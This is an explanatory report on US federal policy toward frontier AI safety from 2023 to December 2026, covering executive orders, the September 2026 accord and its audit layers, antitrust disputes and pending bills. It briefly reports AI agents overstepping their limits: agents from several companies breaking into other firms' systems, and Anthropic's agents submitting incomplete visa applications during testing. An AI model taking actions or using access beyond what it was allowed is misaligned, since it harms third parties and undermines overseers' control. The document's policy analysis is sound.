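# Federal safety standards for frontier AI models and how national policy changes what developers do

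## Frontier models, safety standards and US federal policy since 2023

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and draft a contract, though its makers didn't train it for any of these in particular. A handful of companies in the United States build such models. Since 2023 the federal government has asked them for promises about safety, imposed a reporting requirement, withdrawn it, and asked for promises again. It is fairly easy to find out what these policies contain, but much harder to tell whether they made the companies more or less careful.

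"Most capable" is too vague for a legal text, so laws measure the computing power used in training, the money the developer spent, or the model's test results. Federal documents have not settled on one measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model". The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that this term, unlike the looser usage among AI researchers, included a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), uses capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of cyber skills. A very large model with poor hacking skills could therefore meet the 2023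 size requirement without being a covered frontier model.

The main American developers are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists all five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, among the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies that made promises to the Biden White House in July 2023 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on both lists.

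The accord covers the dangers that most safety standards for these models address. One is cyberattack, where a model that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them gives an attacker skills that used to take years to learn. Another is biological and chemical weapons, where the fear is that a model supplies expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. In both cases a person misuses the model. A model can also act outside its authority without an ill-intentioned user, for instance by entering computer systems it has no permission to access while doing an ordinary task. This had already happened by the time of the accord. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reported that agents from several AI companies, which are models that take actions on computers by themselves, had hacked into other firms in recent months. Laws and company policies call the worst outcomes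 catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, though the exact threshold differs in each.

### Safety standards and safety frameworks

A safety standard is a stated requirement for how a developer tests, secures, releases or monitors a model. A standard is binding if breaking it carries a legal penalty, and voluntary if it rests only on the developer's promise. A developer that publicly breaks such a promise may still face consequences from customers, courts or legislators.

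Developers also write standards for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. In it, the developer sets a capability threshold, describes a test for whether a model has crossed it, and commits to a safeguard that it must apply once a model does.

A hypothetical developer, Harbour AI, sets its threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Before each release, its staff test the new model against twenty replica networks, and they treat the threshold as passed if the model gets into five or more. The next model gets into seven, so Harbour must hold back general release until it has built filters against requests for help with such break-ins and moved the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy, into more secure storage.

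Harbour could become less careful by raising the threshold from five networks to ten, giving the model less time on each one, or changing "must hold back release" to "will consider holding back release". It could also skip the test without changing the document. An outsider who compares two versions of the document will see the changes in wording, but won't be able to tell from them whether the test was skipped.

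### Text, enforcement and signals

People who argue about the effects of "policy" often mean different things by the word. Some mean the text of a statute, an executive order or a signed agreement. Others mean enforcement, or whether anyone checks compliance and what happens after a breach. Officials also send signals through speeches, leaked drafts, invitations and warnings, and companies use these to guess which rules are coming. One signal of special interest is the regulatory threat, the prospect of binding rules if officials judge voluntary conduct inadequate.

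A policy's text and the signal it sends can differ, as they did with the executive order of June 2026. The text sets up a voluntary arrangement for early government access to models and includes a clause against mandatory licensing. TechTarget described the order as voluntary "on paper" but warned that firms with government contracts might have to take part as an unofficial requirement. Interpretations also depended on what the order was compared with. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a fundamental move away from a hands-off approach. Compared with earlier drafts, the order could look like a retreat, since the White House had scrapped a version in May that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. It is therefore debatable whether researchers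 should code the order simply as "tightening".

The September accord is a written agreement with no enforcement mechanism. According to NDTV Profit, it sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the outside auditors it calls for. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. A company relying on those remarks would expect little oversight. But the text quoted by IANS also includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so it retains a mild threat of regulation.

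### Federal policy from 2023 to December 2026

Most federal policy on frontier models has come from presidents. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, but a later president can withdraw it. Biden signed one on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Among other things, Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report to the government. In a further order that January, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

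That plan came out in July 2025, and its purpose was to examine and remove regulations that hold back American AI, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In December, the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to find and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The legislative framework of March 2026 was a proposal to Congress. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) lists child protection, support for creators, free speech and workforce training among the framework's topics, but not catastrophic risk. A July copy of the framework's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still classed it as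 unenacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

After the June order and the September accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

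The midterm elections of 3 November changed what developers can expect, though they changed no rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats took at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that incoming committee chairs were promising to investigate AI companies. Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. On 1 December the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier-model safety, was still under revision. Two days later, administration officials met the accord's signatories and agreed dates with them, which are set out in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. As of 4 December 2026, none of those dates has arrived.

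| Date | Event | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House | Text, voluntary | WilmerHale |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Text, partly binding | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden order | Text withdrawn | Congressional Research Service |
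| July 2025 | The administration publishes its AI Action Plan | Signal: fewer rules | White House |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Text aimed at states; signal to developers | Federal Register |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a national legislative framework | Proposal only | AGORA |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary early access to covered frontier models | Text, voluntary; mixed signal | White House |
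| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Text, voluntary | IANS |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Signal: more oversight | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Signatories agree to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards and aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027 | Dates added to voluntary text | CNA |

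### Why cause is hard to establish

Claiming that a policy change made developers less careful means comparing what they did with what they would have done without the change, which nobody can observe. In many fields, researchers get around this problem by comparing hundreds of firms that a rule applied to with hundreds that it did not. Frontier AI has too few developers for that kind of comparison.

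Four companies took part in both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord. If each had an even chance of weakening its safety framework in any year, whatever federal policy was, all four would do so in the year after a federal change one time in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Even if all four did weaken their frameworks that year, the result would therefore not meet the conventional one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance. This calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the four decisions as independent. The companies watch one another closely, and one that sees a rival drop a costly test has a reason to drop its own. Federal policy also affects all American developers at once, so none can serve as a comparison.

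Policy changes also tend to coincide with jumps in capability. Cameron traced the order that the White House abandoned in May 2026 partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous for public release. Anthropic's caution came before the federal proposal, though someone who looked only at dates might credit the government for it. More generally, a more dangerous model gives its developer a reason to add safeguards and gives officials a reason to act, so both can happen at the same time without either causing the other.

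The accord's effect is also hard to isolate. It followed a run of security incidents and, as Crowell & Moring observed, many developers already had internal safety teams when they signed, while some executives had been voicing similar concerns for weeks. If the signatories have auditors in place by the end of December, that may be partly because they would have done so anyway. They had other reasons to act, too. Crowell & Moring listed private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and foreign governments among those investigating AI harms more aggressively that autumn. Duball reported a class action against OpenAI over an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

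The date of a policy change is debatable, because a company that expects an order may adjust months before it is signed, while one that doubts it may wait for the first sign of enforcement. A researcher studying the June 2026 order could measure from the first draft, the scrapping of that draft, the signing on 2 June or the 1 August deadline for some of its tasks, and get a different result from each.

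Some of what developers do is hidden from outsiders. According to Duball, emails seen by *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack and that the company had not acted on them. Such leaks follow disasters, and companies announce their own successes, so the public record overrepresents both and contains little about routine conduct. The government is no more open. The test for whether a model is a covered frontier model is classified, and the June order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers hand over models. After officials met the large developers in August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the resulting rules were not public. Researchers may therefore not know exactly what the government asked for or how a company responded.

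### What each kind of evidence compares

Researchers cannot make the ideal comparison, so they use other methods. Some build a mathematical model of rival firms and compare spending on safety with and without a rule, holding everything else fixed. This isolates the rule's effect within the model, but real companies may not resemble the modelled ones. Others audit developers by comparing their promises with their later conduct. They can establish that a company broke a promise, but not why.

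A before-and-after study compares the same developer before and after a policy change, for example by comparing two versions of its safety framework. This design is the most vulnerable to capability jumps that coincide with the policy change. Case reports examine a single federal intervention and compare what the company did just before and just after it. If the gap is short enough and the documents are good, a case report can be convincing about that episode, though its findings perhaps won't apply to others.

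Comparisons between jurisdictions look at different laws over the same period, such as a developer's duties under California or European rules and its duties under federal policy. The best version is a natural experiment, in which an event changes the rules for some firms but not others. However, developers tend to release much the same model everywhere, so a strict rule in one jurisdiction can change their conduct in all of them and hide the difference the researcher is looking for.

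Experimenters can assign people at random to different rules, which deals with coincidence and hidden differences better than any other method here. But their subjects are usually students, managers or members of the public, not executives deciding whether to delay a model worth billions. Surveys that ask firms how they would respond to a rule reach people closer to those decisions, but record only what they say they would do.

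Older industries have many firms and long records, which AI lacks. Researchers studying them compare companies that joined a voluntary safety programme with similar companies that didn't, or count accidents before and after a regulator tightened or loosened its rules. The resulting estimates are often far more reliable than any available for AI. How well they apply to AI depends on whether the older industry shared the conditions that matter for frontier developers, above all competition among a few companies racing each other and a hazard that outsiders find hard to measure.

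## What the voluntary federal standards ask of developers

None of the federal standards described here carries a penalty of its own, so their effect depends a lot on how precise they are. A promise to publish a test report by a certain date is far easier to check than a promise to take security seriously.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made eight promises at the White House in July 2023. They said they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft and insider threats, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research social harms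 such as discrimination, and build systems that help with large problems such as disease and climate change.

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model without a report on its abilities and limits, but only the company's staff know how well it guards the model's weights. The research promise doesn't include a spending amount, so almost any project would satisfy it.

The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, but they did face the threat of regulation. In the White House fact sheet announcing the promises, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, Biden's officials also announced plans for an executive order and legislation. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on much the same subjects came into force. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models. So Trump's withdrawal of the Biden order in January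 2025 ended a federal reporting duty but did not release any company from its 2023 promises.

The second set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced them, so they are not strictly a federal standard, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. In the extreme case, a company that could not do so would not develop or release the model.

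That last promise goes further than anything in the later federal texts, but it has a large gap because each company chooses its own thresholds. A company could set them too high for any model to reach and still keep the promise. Companies could also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The duty to publish by a fixed date was much firmer and gave later auditors something definite to check.

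### Government access to unreleased models

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following year, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*, the agreements are memoranda of understanding on safety research, testing and evaluation, and they give the government access to major models before public release. Testing a model directly is much better than relying on its developer's report. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and are normally not binding. A developer that stopped handing over models would lose the institute's help and perhaps some goodwill. Outsiders learn of a test only if the institute or the developer announces it.

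Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a second route and put security agencies in charge of it. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cyber agency, 60 days to set up the route in consultation with other officials.

Officials first had to develop the classified cyber test and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know how close its next model is to that score. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticizes this secrecy. The secrecy has some merit, because attackers could learn from a published test which skills worry the government most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But nobody outside government can tell whether officials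 set the threshold sensibly or moved it for a favoured company.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISI sits. The choice fits the test's narrow scope, which excludes dangers such as help with making a pathogen. The developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model qualifies. The order gives the NSA no power to require the review of a model that its developer has not brought forward.

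If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that release, not the public release. Suppose Harbour AI, the imaginary developer with the twenty replica networks, plans to give its model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April. It could give the government access as early as 30 January, or wait until 27 February, because two days is within "up to 30".

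Harbour and the government would choose the banks and power companies together. The purpose is to strengthen critical infrastructure, and the order also requires officials to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access is therefore at least partly meant to give defenders a head start. The order does not require officials to test the model during the 30 days, nor does it require the developer to fix any problems officials find or to delay release if they are alarmed.

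Accounts differ on whether the 90-day review in the abandoned May draft was mandatory. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes that review as voluntary too, while The Next Web called it mandatory. The White House may therefore have given up only sixty days of access, or also a legal requirement that developers provide it.

A developer that declines to take part, or later withdraws, breaks no rule. The order's instructions on prosecution concern people who use AI to break into computers. The clause against mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits limits only what officials can do under this section. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and officials keep the powers they have under other statutes.

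The order left the details to a framework that agencies would design with developers. On 4 August, three days after the deadline, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. Nolan described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about the rules. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the resulting framework stayed private, and those that have not seen its terms cannot prepare to meet them.

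### The accord and its dates

Trump and the heads of six companies took a different approach in the White House accord of 29 September, a single page titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It covers how a company supervises itself and contains no thresholds or provisions for government access. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the wording, which sets out four layers of control. The companies set dates for these layers when they met administration officials on 3 December, and CNA (2026) reported the terms from a White House statement. The table compares the two texts and lists the questions that remain. In the first row, "alignment" means whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

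| Layer | What the company promised in September | What it agreed in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to computer systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What makes a control "robust" |
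| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | How far the team stands apart from the staff who want to release the model |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what method the auditor uses, who sees the results |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What directors must do about a serious finding |

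Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before its deadline for having minimum standards in place, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to audit against. It is also unclear from the White House statement whether the six signatories will share one set of standards or each write their own.

The two texts also differ on the auditor's job. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". At Harbour, that would mean confirming that staff ran the new model against all twenty replica networks, as the company's manual requires, and that someone read the results. The auditor would not have to ask whether twenty networks are enough, or whether the model is safe to release. Under the December statement, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", which sounds wider. A company could reasonably claim to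 have met either description, but meeting the accord's would cost less because it only takes an audit of the company's paperwork.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods, reporting requirements and any duty to publish among the things the page omits. The company hires and pays its own auditor, and the government does not choose or approve the firm. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional rules, file their opinions publicly and can lose their licences. The accord has no equivalent safeguards, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

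The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report. The accord is stronger on supervision than the Seoul commitments, because it brings in an outside assessor and makes named directors responsible for following up. It is weaker on the decision that matters most, whether to release a model, because it contains no promise to hold one back under any circumstances. A company could carry out all four layers of the accord and still release a model that its own Seoul thresholds would rule out.

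### Who would act on a breach

The accord does not name a supervising agency, and that job has fallen to the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force first met on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on carrying out the accord. Three committees deal with incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Clayton told CNBC that the government would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department, so the force would not impose penalties itself.

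The FTC could act because it polices deceptive claims by businesses, such as a company telling customers that an independent auditor checks its controls when it has no auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats this as a real means of enforcement, and it may be one for promises that are specific enough, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. A company accused of breaking a promise to have "robust" controls could more easily dispute the accusation. Another weakness is that the FTC would punish companies for misleading the public, not for carelessness, so a developer could lower its exposure by promising less.

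Cato also sees the opposite danger, that officials will have too much power. The accord lists the companies' duties but not the government's, so nobody knows what sanctions a company might face or whether a clean audit would protect it from legal action. The accord also leaves officials' other tools untouched. Cato points to the use of export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it regards as close to a ban. A signatory that fell out with the administration might therefore face severe consequences for reasons unrelated to any breach, even though the standard itself contains no penalties.

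Clayton has described the government's role in terms that suit a regulator better than a partner. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him as holding developers responsible when their products break into other people's systems. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems, without invoking any written standard.

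The force is also considering whether developers should be required to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. This question is part of its charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force's report to Trump must also cover standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the initiative lacks authority from Congress. Without that authority, a reporting requirement would be hard to apply to all developers or keep in place.

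### When competitors agree on safety

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. Such meetings carry legal risk because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. For example, if four carmakers agreed not to sell faster cars for three years, buyers would get less for their money, and a court might reject the agreement even if the carmakers argued that slower cars are safer.

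A lawsuit over this problem was filed before the accord existed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow frontier work. The first of his three steps was to place independent evaluators inside the companies, and later steps involved coordination between the companies. He saw the legal difficulty and asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day.

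Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four developers in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that an agreed slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* explains that the plaintiffs accept that any one company may decide to slow down, and object only to rivals making that decision together. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

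That statement helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that the companies wanted to coordinate. But it also describes why a company might be unable to act cautiously unless its rivals do too, which is the best argument for letting them coordinate. To succeed, the plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement, not just that four executives said similar things in public. Altman's position makes this harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as welcoming federal safety requirements while denying that companies need to wait for an exemption to begin work.

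Lawyers assess the antitrust risk of cooperation between competing developers by what the developers discuss. At one end is technical information about threats, such as a new way to get round a model's safeguards. The FTC and the Justice Department stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model for AI. At the other end are agreements about pace, capabilities or release dates, which the 2014 statement does not settle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, a court could see such an agreement as one to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that protects joint research ventures gives only partial protection.

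Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and leads the Super Intelligence Force's law enforcement committee, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that large companies might use safety rules to keep smaller ones out, a complaint the French developer Mistral has also made. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concrete concern. Mondaq reports that his department was considering updated guidance. Guidance would lower the risk of a federal case, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. Only Congress could give firm protection, and senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the defense bill (Gold, *Senators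 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

On 17 November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes rules for its own members. Such a body could set common tests with modest legal risk, but if it told members when they could release a model, it would face the problem that the subscribers have raised.

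The accord mostly avoids this problem because a company acting alone can put each of its four layers in place. The drawback is that the accord does nothing about the pressure to race that the July statement described. A company that waits for its auditor to finish has no assurance that its rivals will wait for theirs.

### Flexible rules or self-policing

National Law Review favours the accord's approach because the technology changes quickly. A regulation that lists the exact tests a model must pass could be out of date within months, whereas a duty to have working controls and have them independently checked would probably last longer. Cato adds that companies can choose a knowledgeable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. After an accident, the audit reports could also help a court distinguish recklessness from a danger that nobody had foreseen.

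Critics question whether a company will act on the result when it has a reason to ignore it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust companies so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents.

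The argument about speed is a good reason to leave the choice of tests to engineers and auditors, but it doesn't justify keeping the results private or attaching no consequence to a bad one. A law could require a yearly audit and publication of the main findings, and fine developers that ignore those findings, without specifying any tests.

Suppose that in February 2027 Harbour's auditor finds that its monitoring system missed a third of the break-ins in a trial. The board committee asks for repairs, but the chief executive releases the model before the engineers have made them. Harbour has broken the fourth layer of the accord, which requires the committee to see that problems are fixed. But Harbour has published nothing, the auditor is probably bound by a confidentiality clause, and customers know only that the company hired an auditor on time.

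A developer that never signed the accord is not in breach of it. Cato raises the case of a new laboratory that reaches the frontier and ignores the accord. Courts might eventually treat the four layers as industry custom and hold every developer to them, but only after someone sues, and in most such cases the harm will already have happened.

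## What binding federal standards would require

Since 2023, the federal government has imposed only one general safety requirement on frontier developers. They had to report what they were doing, and the requirement lasted about a year. Any other binding standard would have to come from bills that Congress has not passed. Those bills differ most on who decides whether a model is safe enough and what the developer may do before that decision.

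### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. A company training or planning to train a powerful enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and the security around it, who held the model's weights, and how the model behaved when testers tried to get something dangerous out of it. Wilful refusal carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

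The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations computers perform during training. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, reaches that total in about 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the act to compel reports, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers that year. In September the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the reporting ended.

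Few finished models, if any, had crossed the threshold by then. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about a fifth of it, so the government was likely to learn mostly about developers' plans. Because the department kept the answers confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting requirement made any developer test more carefully. The requirement also set no minimum safety standard, so a developer could report alarming results, release the model anyway and still comply.

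### Rules for methods, outcomes and plans

Anyone drafting a stronger rule has to choose what to specify and what to leave to the developer. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described the options in a 2003 article, *Management-Based Regulation*. A regulator can prescribe the method a firm must use, set an outcome it must reach, or require it to write and follow a plan for its own hazards.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. An inspector can check fairly easily whether such a switch exists and works. But the switch would not stop a stolen copy running on other computers, and a developer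 could install it and neglect every other safeguard.

The FRONTIER Act, a much more detailed House bill, contains something close to an outcome rule. Licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Harbour AI's next model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 40, the expected loss is $12.5 billion a year and the model fails. But nobody can yet tell a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-40 chance for an event that has never happened.

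The same bill would also require developers above a certain size to write, publish and follow a safety framework of the kind many already have. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits hazards where the regulator can't measure results cheaply and doesn't know enough about each firm to choose its methods. In food safety, a standard example, each plant works out where contamination could enter its production line and monitors those points. Frontier AI fits both conditions well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, after an earlier period in which OpenAI openly called for licensing.

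The weakness is that a firm can write an undemanding plan. FRONTIER addresses this partly by having officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. It also requires firms to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, which could include Harbour raising its threshold from five replica networks to ten.

### The bills as of December 2026

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. LawAI, a legal think tank, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her to support the bill.

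Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors split up the draft because the whole would have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the safety part on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two committees. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December.

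The election changed the negotiations over the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, reported on 1 December that Trahan was revising it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would widen the rules on reporting incidents. It would also require disclosures and audits from developers whose AI systems do much of the work of building the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement.

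Two stronger proposals joined it that week: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

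A Senate group of John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating separately since before the election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes terms that Reuters obtained from aides and others close to the talks. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

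| Bill | Status and date | Who is covered | Testing and audit | Power to block a model | Effect on state law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (H.R. 9925) | Referred to committee, 23 July 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Yearly outside audit for large developers; licensed verifier for very large ones | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | LegiScan; Saxena; bill text |
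| FRONTIER Act as revised | Obernolte not signed on, 1 December 2026 | Developers of advanced AI | Adds audits for recursive self-improvement | Government can block dangerous models | Overrides only weaker state laws | Lau and colleagues; Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill, 4 December 2026 | Developers of advanced AI | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Hashim and colleagues |
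| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 December 2026 | Developers of advanced AI | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Hashim and colleagues |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | In negotiation with no published text, 14 September 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Negotiators disagree on who runs the tests | Government can block unsafe models; developer can go to federal court | Overrides state AI laws | Stan |
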